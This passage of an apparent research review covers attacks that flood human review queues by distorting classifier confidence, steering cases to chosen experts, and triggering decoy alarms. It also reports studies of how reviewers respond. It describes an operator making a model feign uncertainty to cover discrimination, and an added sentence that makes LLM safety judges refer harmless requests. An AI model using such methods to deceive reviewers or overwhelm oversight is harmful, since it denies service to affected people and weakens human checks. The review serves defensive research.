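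They defined overconfidence and underconfidence attacks but tested only overconfidence attacks, listing underconfidence attacks as the first item of future work. In one test, they mixed 600 pictures from familiar classes with 900 from classes the model had never seen. Normally, the model was less confident about the unfamiliar pictures and rejected them first. After a strong enough attack on the unfamiliar pictures, it rejected the familiar ones first.

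The overconfidence attack could also help in a flood. A thief who fills a bank's review queue with doubtful payments still has to get one fraudulent payment through, which is easier if the software classifies it as legitimate with high confidence and never refers it to a reviewer.

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma (2024) tested attacks on a model's calibration, which is the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right in 70% of the cases to which it gives a confidence of 0.7. The underconfidence attack, which lowers the model's confidence, worked on the two main kinds of image network, with or without knowledge of the model's inner workings. A small number of queries seriously distorted the confidence without changing the predicted labels. Existing defences and the new ones Obadinma designed had significant limitations.

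By early 2024, researchers had made the part of the flooding attack that targets the classifier work in the laboratory, at least on images. These results don't apply directly to payments. An attacker can slightly darken a thousand pixels without anyone noticing, but a payment has only a few dozen details, and the bank records many of them itself. The attacker can choose the amount and time of a payment but can't change the customer's history.

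### Whether ordinary defences help

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. It was unclear whether this would also protect confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv had tried it on EfficientNetB0 and seen no significant gain. With the smaller budget, adversarial training reduced the average risk from 18.5% to 12.7% when the attacker could see only labels, but the risk rose from 55% to 57% when the attacker had full knowledge.

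*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also reports that adversarial training gives only partial protection. An attack still raised an adversarially trained model's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 9.03 to 13.54 percentage points. The paper adds that an attacker could also deny service by disturbing the calibration figures an operator monitors until the operator can no longer rely on the system.

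Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues were more optimistic in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024). They took 23 adversarially trained image classifiers from a public collection and attacked each one to both raise and lower its uncertainty, using 8,000 images per dataset. For each image they measured the uncertainty span, the difference between the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could reach. Excluding one model on which their attack may not work properly, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. An attacker could therefore move the uncertainty by about 15% to 40% of the full scale on average.

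Ledda and colleagues consider this good evidence of robustness, because attackers completely broke undefended models in their earlier work. But the earlier work tested overconfidence attacks, and all 23 models in the later test had the defence. The results therefore show which defended models hold up best, but are weaker evidence of how much the defence itself protects against underconfidence.

In several models, the underconfidence attack barely affected some pictures and left the model almost entirely uncertain about others. A review desk needs to know how many cases fall below the threshold, and that number can differ greatly between two models with the same average span.

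Ledda and colleagues prove, for two categories and under idealised conditions, that adversarial training makes a model less confident even when nobody is attacking. This side effect could matter more to reviewers than the protection the training offers. Suppose 97% of payments of a certain kind are legitimate, and a bank automatically clears payments when its classifier's confidence is at least 0.95. An ideal ordinary classifier gives these payments a confidence of 0.97, so the bank clears them. If attacks during training can shift the model's probabilities by 0.1, the ideal robust classifier gives the same payments a confidence of 0.876, and they all go to a reviewer. The bank could restore the old workload by lowering the threshold to 0.86, but only if someone realises that the meaning of the scores has changed.

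One tested model, an extreme case, had the narrowest reliable span on CIFAR-10. It classified 85.7% of the unaltered pictures correctly, but its average confidence was only about 47%. With a threshold of 0.95, it would refer more than half of all cases to human reviewers even without an attack. An attacker can't lower such a model's confidence much because it is rarely high.

### Training for stable confidence

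*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) compared several adversarial training methods under identical conditions. It found that methods that made a model harder to fool often made its confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with basic adversarial training, one recent method raised accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, from 68.05% to 69.90%. But its score for errors that selective prediction fails to filter out got slightly worse, rising from 7.85 to 8.00 (lower is better).

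Their own method, evidential adversarial training, makes the network output the amount of evidence for each category as well as the most likely category. If the evidence, after a standard adjustment, amounts to 9 units for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the network gives "cat" a probability of 90%. With 90 units and 10, the probability is the same, but the larger total indicates more evidence behind the prediction. During training, the method searches for small changes to the picture that disturb these amounts the most, and penalises the network for the disturbance. Compared with the best earlier method, it raised average accuracy from 70.29% to 71.84% and lowered the error score from 7.68 to 6.52.

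Sournac and colleagues also prove that the decision to accept or refer a case stays the same if the attack changes the uncertainty by less than the case's distance from the threshold. This helps protect clear cases, but it offers little protection for cases already close to the threshold, which someone trying to flood a review desk would choose to submit.

The two goals of such a defence are also in tension. It should keep the model confident when a change is harmless, which keeps cases away from reviewers, but make the model unsure when a change would fool it, which sends cases to them. Referring a case is clearly better than making a confident mistake, but a failed attempt to fool the model still takes some of a reviewer's time. Sournac and colleagues tested their method with attacks that try to cause wrong answers, so their results are more informative about the second goal than about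 an attacker whose only aim is to create referrals.

### Steering cases to a chosen expert

Some systems use a rule to assign each case either to a model or to one of several experts, and an attacker can target that assignment instead of the classifier. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) studied such systems in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* and suggest that the motive could be money rather than sabotage. If a medical platform pays specialists per case, an attacker who works with one of them could send that specialist extra cases and share the fees.

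Montreuil and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, with one model and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time in its own categories and guessed in the others. The first expert knew 58 categories, the second 47 and the third 5. The attacker made small changes to the pictures, either to disrupt the allocation of cases in general or to send cases to a particular expert. Montreuil and colleagues also tested a defence called SARD, which trains the allocation rule against the worst small change an attacker could make.

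| Attack | Chosen expert's own accuracy | Standard system | System with SARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| General disruption | – | 17.2% | 49.8% |
| Steering to expert 1 | 53.9% | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Steering to expert 2 | 45.1% | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Steering to expert 3 | 5.8% | 13.4% | 64.8% |

Montreuil and colleagues report accuracy, not how many cases each expert received. When the attacker steered cases to the first expert, the standard system's overall accuracy was almost the same as that expert's own, and the same was true of the second. This strongly suggests that nearly every case went to the chosen expert. A person in that position would be flooded with cases, even if the total number had not changed.

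SARD limits the damage considerably, but it lowers accuracy by almost six points when there is no attack. A computer can't efficiently minimise the true loss from bad allocations under attack, so SARD minimises a smoother substitute. Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a rule that gets close to the minimum of the substitute also gets close to the best possible allocation against small changes. The proof concerns the training objective and doesn't establish a particular accuracy under attack. General disruption still lowered the defended system's accuracy by 17 points.

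The simulated experts are equally accurate whether they receive ten cases or ten thousand, and the allocation rule doesn't depend on how many cases are waiting. A rule that adjusted to the backlog, such as the ones Lykouris and Weng or Saketos and colleagues propose, would eventually stop sending cases to an overloaded expert and might instead send them to someone less suitable or leave them to the machine.

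### Operators who make their own models unsure

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the organisation running a model can itself be the attacker, using uncertainty as a cover for discrimination. A lender that wants to avoid customers from a certain district can't openly reject them all, but it can train its model to give low-confidence outputs for them and then tell each applicant that the system couldn't reach a decision. The paper presents an attack called Mirage that lowers a model's confidence in selected regions of its input, such as applicants with a particular combination of characteristics, and leaves it normal elsewhere.

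This denies service to the applicants, whether or not there are reviewers. If the lender sends undecided applications to a few employees, the applicants wait in a queue the lender created, and the delay looks like caution. Rabanser (2025) points out in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, that such a model can remain highly accurate. An auditor who checks only accuracy would therefore find nothing wrong.

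The proposed detection method checks calibration. Suppose the model gives applicants from the district a confidence of 0.6, but its predictions about them are right 95% of the time. Genuine uncertainty would not produce such a gap. An auditor can look for it by running the model on a reference dataset with known outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues add zero-knowledge proofs to stop the lender from making up the scores it reports. These cryptographic proofs let the lender show that a score came from the model it uses without revealing the model.

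The audit can work only if the reference dataset contains enough people from the group the lender wants to avoid, and a lender that helps choose the dataset has a reason to leave them out. The audit would also miss the outside attackers described earlier, who alter the inputs rather than the model. An operator might detect these attackers by comparing reviewers' verdicts with the model's confidence. If reviewers confirm the model's provisional answer in 99 of 100 cases where its confidence was 0.7, something is lowering that confidence. But this test needs careful verdicts, and reviewers give few of those during a flood.

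### From scores to a queue

Almost all of these studies measure properties of models, such as accuracy, entropy or calibration error. The number of cases that reach people also depends on the threshold, how many inputs the attacker controls and how many of those fall below the threshold after the attack. In the bank example, 200 payments a day need 20 hours of review. If an attacker submitted 300 extra payments and half of them fell below the threshold, the bank would have 350 cases to review, which would take 35 hours and five reviewers instead of three. If only a tenth fell below it, review would take 23 hours. The image studies don't report what share of inputs an underconfidence attack pushes below a fixed threshold.

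Sournac and colleagues measured how many attacked pictures a model could classify alone if the user tolerated a 5% error. The share was between 18% and 26% for three strong earlier defences, which would leave about three quarters or more of the pictures for someone else. This assumes that every picture is under attack and that the user knows where to set the threshold, so it is close to a worst case.

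*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) comes closest to directly counting the referrals such an attack causes. It compares systems that judge whether a request to an AI model is safe, and that can pass a request, block it or send it for review. One test tried to fill the review queue with harmless requests by adding a sentence to each. Judges that use GLM language models did not pass 9% to 12% of the harmless requests before the sentence was added, and 19% to 31% afterwards. The sentence had no clear effect on judges that use GPT models or on a specialised judge called JEV. These figures include blocked requests as well as those sent for review, so the number of referrals could be lower.

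The attack roughly doubled or tripled the yield per request, even against the weaker judges. An attacker could get the same result by sending two or three times as many ordinary requests, since about a tenth of them already fail to pass. The added sentence is therefore most useful where the operator limits how many requests each user can send.

Another test in *Same Attack, Different Judge* shows how an attack on accuracy can create work for people. Attempts to make JEV treat 79 flagged requests more leniently succeeded with 19, of which 12 moved from "block" to "review" and 7 moved to "pass". All 7 that passed had a confidence below 0.7, so an operator who sent low-confidence verdicts to a person would have caught them, provided that the person had time to look and judged each case correctly.

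None of these studies includes a human reviewer. Montreuil and colleagues come closest, but their simulated experts don't tire or see how uncertain the model was. Seeing that uncertainty could strongly affect a reviewer's judgment. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, warns that a referral "does not remove error but relocates it". It cites a study in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

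## Experiments on people who decide when the machine is unsure

Tag and colleagues expected uncertain output from a machine to make the person reading it uncertain too. Such output could also save reviewers effort by showing which cases need a close look. Experiments with several hundred people give some support to both ideas. Most of the experiments used pictures as cases and recruited reviewers online. Everyone worked through a fixed set of cases, so no backlog could build up.

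### Green and yellow borders

Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, compared two image classifiers. One reported high confidence whether or not it was right. The other was calibrated, so its confidence was a better guide to its accuracy. Each of the 130 participants worked with one classifier.

*Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025) describes the task and analyses what participants wrote about it. In each of ten rounds, participants saw 15 pictures of cats and dogs with the classifier's labels and had 15 seconds to correct an average of three mistakes. A green border meant a confidence of at least 80%, and a yellow border meant less. Participants started with a bonus of $10 and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up with a wrong label.

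With only one second per picture, people had limited attention, and the calibrated model's yellow borders showed them where to direct it. Meyers and colleagues report that people with a calibrated model performed better in one experiment and decided faster in another. These participants also rated the model more highly and were more willing to rely on it. In *Are you sure about that?*, Capiola, Harris and colleagues varied accuracy and confidence separately. People did worst with a model that was often wrong but highly confident.

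People can miss errors even when every error is flagged. Harris, Capiola and colleagues, in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (2025), gave 130 people five rounds of 15 pictures, with 18 seconds per round. Each round contained five wrong labels, all marked with yellow borders. For half of the participants, the mislabelled pictures were cats and dogs. For the others, they were animals the model had never learned to classify, such as squirrels. Participants corrected an average of 4.57 of the five errors on cats and dogs and 4.25 of the five on other animals, so they missed 9% and 15% of the flagged errors. Those who saw the other animals were also about half a second faster, and Harris and colleagues suggest that they may have grown complacent, though the differences were small.

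Some participants didn't trust the borders at all and checked every picture. One wrote that having to do so "defeats the purpose of the algorithm".

Yellow borders save attention only when few pictures have them. A participant who checks only the five pictures with yellow borders has 3.6 seconds for each. If an attacker lowered the classifier's confidence in five correctly labelled pictures, ten pictures would have yellow borders, half of them false alarms, and the participant would have 1.8 seconds for each. If all 15 pictures had yellow borders, the colours would carry no information, and the participant would have to check every picture at 1.2 seconds each.

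### Good and bad advisers

A confidence display can also do harm. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people each sort 192 distorted pictures into 16 categories. Participants answered alone, saw a classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. They worked with one of three classifiers, which were worse than the average person, about as good, or better. For 66 participants, shades of green showed the classifier's confidence in each category, while the other 69 saw only its top answer.

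The confidence display raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier and lowered them by 23% with the worst. It made no clear difference with the middle one. Someone who would otherwise have been right 70% of the time would be right about 73% of the time with the best classifier's display and 64% with the worst one's. The display also made people more likely to change their first answer when they had the worst classifier, and less likely when they had the best.

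The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so its displayed confidence may have misled people about when to trust it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues note that their design can't separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy. An attack that only lowers confidence would separate them, because it worsens calibration without changing the classifier's answers. If poor calibration made people less accurate in this experiment, such an attack could do the same to reviewers.

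Calibration may not be ideal either. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou) presents initial evidence that people can do better when the display overstates the model's confidence. A bank that did this would hide some of the doubt that caused the referral, and would have to be sure that its reviewers didn't simply confirm more of the software's answers.

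### Telling people that the machine has deferred

A system can also leave out the numbers and show only that it has passed the case on. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which are often triggered by something such as wind or heat when no animal is present. Their system referred the 1% of pictures on which the classifier was least reliable. They estimated that this would cut the monthly human work from 302 hours to about three. Each further percentage point of referrals would therefore add roughly three hours.

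In the experiment, 198 people each judged 80 referred pictures. For 20 pictures they saw no message, for 20 a note that the model had deferred, for 20 the model's prediction, and for 20 both. Bondi and colleagues chose the pictures so that the model was right about exactly half.

People were right 58.4% of the time when they got no message and 61.9% of the time when they were told only that the model had deferred. Seeing the prediction made them less accurate on average. When the prediction was wrong and they weren't told that the model had deferred, they were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

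The people and the classifier tended to struggle with the same pictures. In the conditions that hid the prediction, participants were right about 66.3% of the pictures the model had classified correctly and 50.5% of those it had got wrong. This supports the suspicion that referred cases are harder than average for people too. It also explains why the predictions did more harm than good, because most participants would have agreed with the model anyway on pictures it got right, so its advice added little there.

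Bondi and colleagues believe the deferral note helped because people inferred that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder. They didn't record how long people took, so the extra 3.5 points may have required more time or effort. The session lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and a reviewer who sees the same note on every case for eight hours probably wouldn't keep concentrating harder because of it.

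A later experiment with doctors and other clinicians was less encouraging. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states for *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician judged nine written cases based on real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease), which need different treatments and can occur together.

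The clinicians handled the first three cases alone. For the other six, they had an AI system that estimated how likely each cause was. One group saw all the estimates. For the other group, the system withheld the estimates likely to do harm and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". About 89% of the withheld estimates were wrong. The results below cover only the diagnoses for which the system would have withheld its estimate.

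| Setting | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given | Rated difficulty (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% | 1.17 |
| Estimates shown | 50% | 41% | 55% | 1.20 |
| Estimates withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% | 1.27 |

Withholding the bad estimates prevented the unneeded treatments they had caused, but clinicians still missed 42% of the needed treatments, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They had confirmed beforehand that a withheld estimate gave no information about the patient. Even so, some may have taken a missing estimate to mean that the disease was absent, or the causes still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. The share of needed treatments missed rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had.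 Experience may protect against the effect, but the experienced group was also older and included a larger share of physicians.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared referred pictures with and without a note, while Jabbour and colleagues compared a machine that withheld some of its estimates with no machine at all. A deferral note might well be better than an unexplained referral and still leave people worse off than having no machine. Jabbour's clinicians also saw estimates for the patient's other possible diseases, which could draw attention away from the missing one. A payment with one overall fraud score is more like Bondi's pictures, while a payment with separate scores for a stolen card, a hijacked account and money laundering is more like the hospital cases.

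The difficulty ratings are the closest any of these experiments came to measuring workload. Clinicians rated the cases slightly harder when the machine deferred, by a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. This fits the fear that deferrals make reviewers less certain, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test the increase for statistical significance. The ratings also don't show whether clinicians needed more time, which would lengthen a queue.

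### Trust after an attack

An attacker could also try to make people stop using the machine's advice. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (2023), Lu, Li and colleagues asked 225 people to identify birds from nine groups, such as sparrows and gulls, with help from a classifier that was normally 96% accurate. Participants gave an answer, saw the classifier's, and then made a final choice.

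The attack altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the classifier gave a wrong answer. The five were chosen at random for some participants, while for others they were pictures that people were predicted to feel sure about. Lu and colleagues based this prediction on how much 179 earlier participants had agreed with one another. The attack left the last ten pictures unaltered, and the classifier was right about all of them.

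On those ten, people who had seen the classifier fail on easy birds agreed with it less often than people who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched to the classifier's answer when it differed from their own. The timing of the attacks explained only about 2% of the variation in agreement. Because everyone in the experiment experienced an attack, the results show which errors reduce trust more, but not how much an attack reduces trust in total.

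*Position* draws the hopeful conclusion from research of this kind that corrupting the machine's output is a self-limiting attack. Errors make people lose trust in the machine and stop following it, so the attacker can no longer influence their decisions through it. The paper's simulations also suggest this, since more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and a few well-timed ones could do more.

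The argument holds for an attacker who wants people to accept wrong answers, but a flooding attacker wants to keep people busy, and a reviewer who stops relying on the software has to do more of the work. Suppose a fraud reviewer who trusts the software's provisional labels needs four minutes per payment on average, and one who distrusts them needs six. If the attacker adds no cases and both reviewers receive nine payments an hour, the queue formula gives an average time from arrival to decision of 10 minutes for the first reviewer and an hour for the second.

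People can distrust a machine even when it makes no mistakes. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) notes that low machine confidence may lead people to prefer human judgement. But in an experiment in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, eight people reported about 34% more trust in a classifier that asked for help when unsure than in an equally accurate one that didn't account for its uncertainty. A machine might therefore keep its users' trust while giving them more and more work.

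Overload could also lead reviewers to rely on the AI again. *Position* cites studies in which people under tight deadlines tended to follow the AI. A distrustful reviewer who checks everything falls behind, and then has a reason to accept the machine's labels unchecked. Lu and colleagues could not observe this, because their participants did not build up a backlog by taking longer over a bird. If reviewers do go back to accepting labels because they are hurried, their distrust will no longer limit the attack when the queue is longest.

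### Sharing cases out under a limit

One response is to give reviewers no more cases than they can handle. In learning to defer, a system learns from past decisions when to refer a case to a person. Many of these methods ignore reviewers' limits, so if one expert is better than the software and every colleague, they send that expert everything. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed DeCCaF, which assigns cases within a separate limit for each person.

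DeCCaF has three parts. A classifier estimates how likely each case is to be fraud. Another model estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge that case correctly. It learns this from old decisions and needs only one reviewer's verdict per case, which matters because a bank rarely pays nine people to examine the same application. The third part takes a batch of cases, such as one day's, and searches for the best overall assignment:

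maximise Σ P(i, a) × A(i, a), with every case assigned once and each reviewer j receiving H(j) cases.

P(i, a) is the estimated chance that decision-maker a gets case i right, and A(i, a) is 1 if a receives the case and 0 otherwise. The limits H(j) can change daily without retraining, for example when someone is on holiday. They can also be maximums instead of exact numbers. Alves and colleagues give more serious mistakes more weight when they train the two models.

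A small example shows why the batch matters. Suppose three payments are in doubt, and Ana and Ben each have time to decide one. A wrong decision costs $1,000 for payments A and B and $400 for payment C. The software has a 30% chance of being wrong about A, so its expected cost for that payment is $300. Each of the other entries is likewise the decision-maker's chance of error multiplied by the cost of a wrong decision.

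| Payment | Software | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $50 | $100 |
| B | $400 | $50 | $300 |
| C | $100 | $20 | $40 |

Without limits, Ana would get all three payments, at an expected cost of $120. With a limit of one payment each, a system that handles payments in order of arrival gives A to Ana, the best person for it, then B to Ben and C to the software, for a total expected cost of $450. The best assignment still gives C to the software but gives A to Ben and B to Ana, which lowers the total to $250. Ana is equally good at A and B, but Ben is much worse at B than at A.

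Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model raised alerts, and DeCCaF divided them equally among a classifier and nine simulated analysts. In the main setting, missing a fraud was about 17 times as costly as rejecting an honest applicant. The analysts in one scenario caught 83% of the frauds among the alerts they saw and wrongly rejected 28% of the honest applicants. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and costs, DeCCaF did as well as or significantly better than the alternatives and reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average.

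That saving comes from matching cases to people, with total human work fixed. The simulated analysts' errors follow a formula. Real analysts might differ from one another less predictably, and the saving would then be smaller.

### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

DeCCaF assumes that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same throughout the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites evidence against this. In a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. That is about 28 false alarms per 100 healthy women instead of 17. Mou and colleagues also examined the records of people who had labelled simple pictures online. Nine of those who had passed the attention checks were at least 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half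 of their session than in the first.

Their method makes Mozannar and Sontag's referral rule depend on time by comparing the classifier with the expert's current accuracy instead of a fixed one. The same doubtful payment might therefore go to a reviewer in the morning and stay with the software in the afternoon. A neural network with a memory estimates the expert's current accuracy from the sequence of cases and whether the expert's latest verdicts were correct.

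Mou and colleagues tested the method on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and hateful posts, using simulated experts. For the everyday pictures, each expert's accuracy followed that of one of three real people in the labelling records. The method raised the system's overall accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% with the expert based on the person whose accuracy fell most sharply, and by 2.2 and 0.9 points with the other two. The gains were similar when they replayed 200 real answers from each person, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. For the X-rays, they exaggerated the drift to make differences between methods visible, so those gains are weak evidence of how the method would perform in real hospitals.

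Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of the session. Withholding all feedback about the expert's verdicts lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern, as a reviewer in an unexpected flood probably would. But the system receives verdicts only on the cases it refers. If it classifies a reviewer as tired and stops referring cases, it can't detect when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest still sending an occasional case to check.

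Their simulated experts perform better or worse at set times, regardless of how many cases they receive, so a flood would not tire them. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, by contrast, each referral brings the reviewer closer to exhaustion. One simulated reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100% as it warms up, then falls towards 70% as it reads more cases. The paper mentions a real radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. A workload limit would have kept the radiologist from reading so many, but someone else would have had to read the rest.

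### What a flood does to a system with limits

With strict limits, a flood changes which cases the reviewers see, not how long they work. Suppose an attacker adds two payments, D and E, to the three in the example and designs them to look like $1,000 payments that the software can only guess about. The software's expected cost is $500 for each, compared with $50 for Ana and $100 for Ben. The best assignment now gives the decoys to Ana and Ben and leaves A, B and C to the software. The expected cost of the three genuine payments rises from $250 to $800, even though the assignment is still optimal by the system's estimates.

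The system reserves its limited human reviews for cases where a person improves most on the machine, so the best decoys confuse the software but are easy for people. Tag and colleagues feared a different attack, in which unclear cases wear reviewers down. With easy decoys, reviewers might even finish early, because the limit is on the number of cases, not the time spent. A bank that noticed this could raise the limit and offset some of the attack's effect.

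The same thing happens on a larger scale. Three fraud reviewers who spend six minutes on each payment can check 240 a day, which covers the usual 200 doubtful ones. If an attacker adds 300 that the system can't tell apart from the rest, the reviewers can check only 240 of the 500. On average, they see 96 of the original 200, and the software decides the other 104. A fraudulent payment among the original 200 therefore has a 52% chance of avoiding human review. If it does, and the software rates it "legitimate" at 0.73, it goes through.

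The damage this does depends on how well the software handles the cases it would normally pass to people. Alves and colleagues warn against a popular training method, which Mozannar and Sontag also use, that trains the classifier and the referral rule together. The classifier specialises in the cases it will keep and performs worst on those meant for people, which return to it when no reviewer is free. For this reason, DeCCaF trains its classifier on all cases.

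The bank could not detect such an attack from its reviewers' workload or accuracy, because the reviewers would handle no more than their limit and might decide every case correctly. To detect it, the bank would have to count the doubtful payments that never reached a reviewer.

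## A mathematical model of flooding operators with decoy alarms

Capping the number of cases doesn't help reviewers if new alarms keep them from finishing any inspection. This can happen in a control room, where each new alarm appears on the screen immediately. Huang and Zhu (2021), engineers at New York University, modelled this problem in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*. In an IDoS attack, the attacker triggers many decoy alarms to use up people's attention and hides real attacks among them. The results come from calculation and simulation, without human participants.

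### Early tools for raising false alarms

Around 2001, several programmers independently wrote tools that made intrusion detectors raise false alarms. Many detectors compared network traffic with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks, and raised an alarm at every match. The signatures of Snort, a free detector, were public, so a tool could produce harmless traffic that matched them. In *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) called this "squealing", because Snort's logo is a pig. Their tool, which they did not release, imitated almost all of Snort's signatures. Another tool, Stick, could send 450 fake attacks within two seconds.

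Patton and colleagues thought an attacker could use such false alarms to conceal a real attack or to discredit the detector's evidence. They also described "target conditioning", in which the attacker repeatedly sets off the same harmless alarm until the security staff mark it as false and filter it out. The attacker then carries out a real attack using the activity that the staff now ignore.

In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) noted that attackers used an "alert storm" to desensitise administrators. They generated similar traffic to test detectors. An existing tool called Snot triggered the correct alarm for only 528 of 1,212 signatures on a newer version of Snort, so such tools can go out of date when the defender updates the detector. Neither group measured how people reacted to the false alarms.

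### Alarms that interrupt one another

In Huang and Zhu's model, alarms arrive at random at an average rate β. Each one comes from either a real attack or a decoy attack, which they call a feint. The alarm has a category label, such as the part of the system under attack, but doesn't show whether the attack is real. The reviewer has to inspect the alarm and can decide that the attack is real, a decoy, or of unknown type.

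In the model, an inspection takes an uninterrupted time τ. If another alarm appears before the inspection is finished, the reviewer turns to the new alarm and the earlier case remains unknown. The reviewer cannot return to the earlier case later.

Huang and Zhu's main example is a nuclear power plant operator whose screen shows warnings among readings of temperature, pressure and flow. They consider training operators to cope with more alarms, which takes time and may not work, and hiring more operators, which costs money and requires coordination. They prefer to let software mute some alarms, for example by showing them in a pale colour without sound.

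The software highlights every m-th alarm and mutes the m − 1 alarms in between. The reviewer notices only highlighted alarms and inspects each one until the next highlighted one appears. The software dismisses muted alarms as unknown. Huang and Zhu mention that these could instead go to a colleague or wait in a queue, but they assume that there are usually too many alarms for the available staff and that the alarms can't wait.

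### How muting buys time

The reviewer can finish inspecting a highlighted alarm if fewer than m new alarms arrive during the time τ. When alarms arrive at random, the probability that exactly n arrive in that time is e^(−βτ) · (βτ)^n/n!, which is known as the Poisson distribution. Adding up the probabilities for every n from 0 to m − 1 gives the chance of finishing. Multiplying this by p, the reviewer's accuracy when there is enough time, gives the chance of a correct decision on a highlighted alarm:

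p · e^(−βτ) · Σ(n=0 to m−1) (βτ)^n/n!

Suppose 12 alarms arrive per hour and each takes ten minutes to inspect, so on average two arrive in the time needed to inspect one (βτ = 2). Suppose also that the reviewer always decides correctly when there is enough time (p = 1).

| Alarms highlighted | Chance of a correct decision on a highlighted alarm | Correct decisions per arriving alarm |
|---|---|---|
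| Every alarm | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Every second | 0.406 | 0.203 |
| Every third | 0.677 | 0.226 |
| Every fourth | 0.857 | 0.214 |

Without muting, the reviewer starts 12 inspections an hour and completes only 1.6 of them on average. If the software highlights every third alarm, the reviewer starts four and completes 2.7. Highlighting every fourth alarm makes each inspection more likely to succeed, but the reviewer then starts too few of them.

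If an attacker doubles the rate to 24 alarms an hour, βτ rises to 4. The yield, or number of correct decisions per arriving alarm, falls to 0.018 without muting and to 0.079 if the software still highlights every third alarm. Highlighting every sixth alarm gives the highest yield, 0.131.

After this change, the reviewer completes about 3.1 inspections an hour instead of 2.7, because the time between highlighted alarms varies less when each interval covers six arrivals rather than three. But if all the extra alarms are decoys, the chance that the reviewer identifies a particular real attack falls from 22.6% to 13.1%, even though a manager who counts completed inspections would see an improvement during the flooding.

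The yield depends only on the product βτ, so a sponge-style attack that doubles the inspection time per alarm lowers the yield as much as a flood that doubles the number of alarms. Huang and Zhu later called this the "product principle of attention".

### What an unresolved alarm costs

The worked example counts only correct decisions, whereas Huang and Zhu use two other measures. One is the attack's severity level, the chance that the reviewer fails to reach a correct decision on a highlighted alarm. In their simulation, 60% of alarms are decoys. Given enough time, the reviewer recognises every decoy and 90% of real attacks. As m grows, the severity level falls towards 4%, because real attacks make up 40% of highlighted alarms and the reviewer still misjudges a tenth of them. This measure leaves out the muted alarms, so highlighting only one alarm in a hundred would look almost perfect.

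Their other measure, risk, includes the muted alarms. The model assigns a reward to each correct decision and a penalty to each wrong decision and each alarm that remains unknown, muted or not. It adds these up over time, giving less weight to later ones. If the penalty for an unknown alarm is much larger than the reward for a correct decision, highlighting every alarm gives the lowest risk, a strategy Huang and Zhu call "spray and pray". If the amounts are similar, some muting helps. In one example, risk fell as m rose to about four and then increased again. They call this the "law of rational risk-reduction inattention".

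The case for spray and pray depends partly on how the model adds up costs. It discounts future costs once per inspection, but an inspection with m = 4 covers four alarms and takes about four times as long as one with m = 1. The totals for different values of m therefore cover different numbers of alarms.

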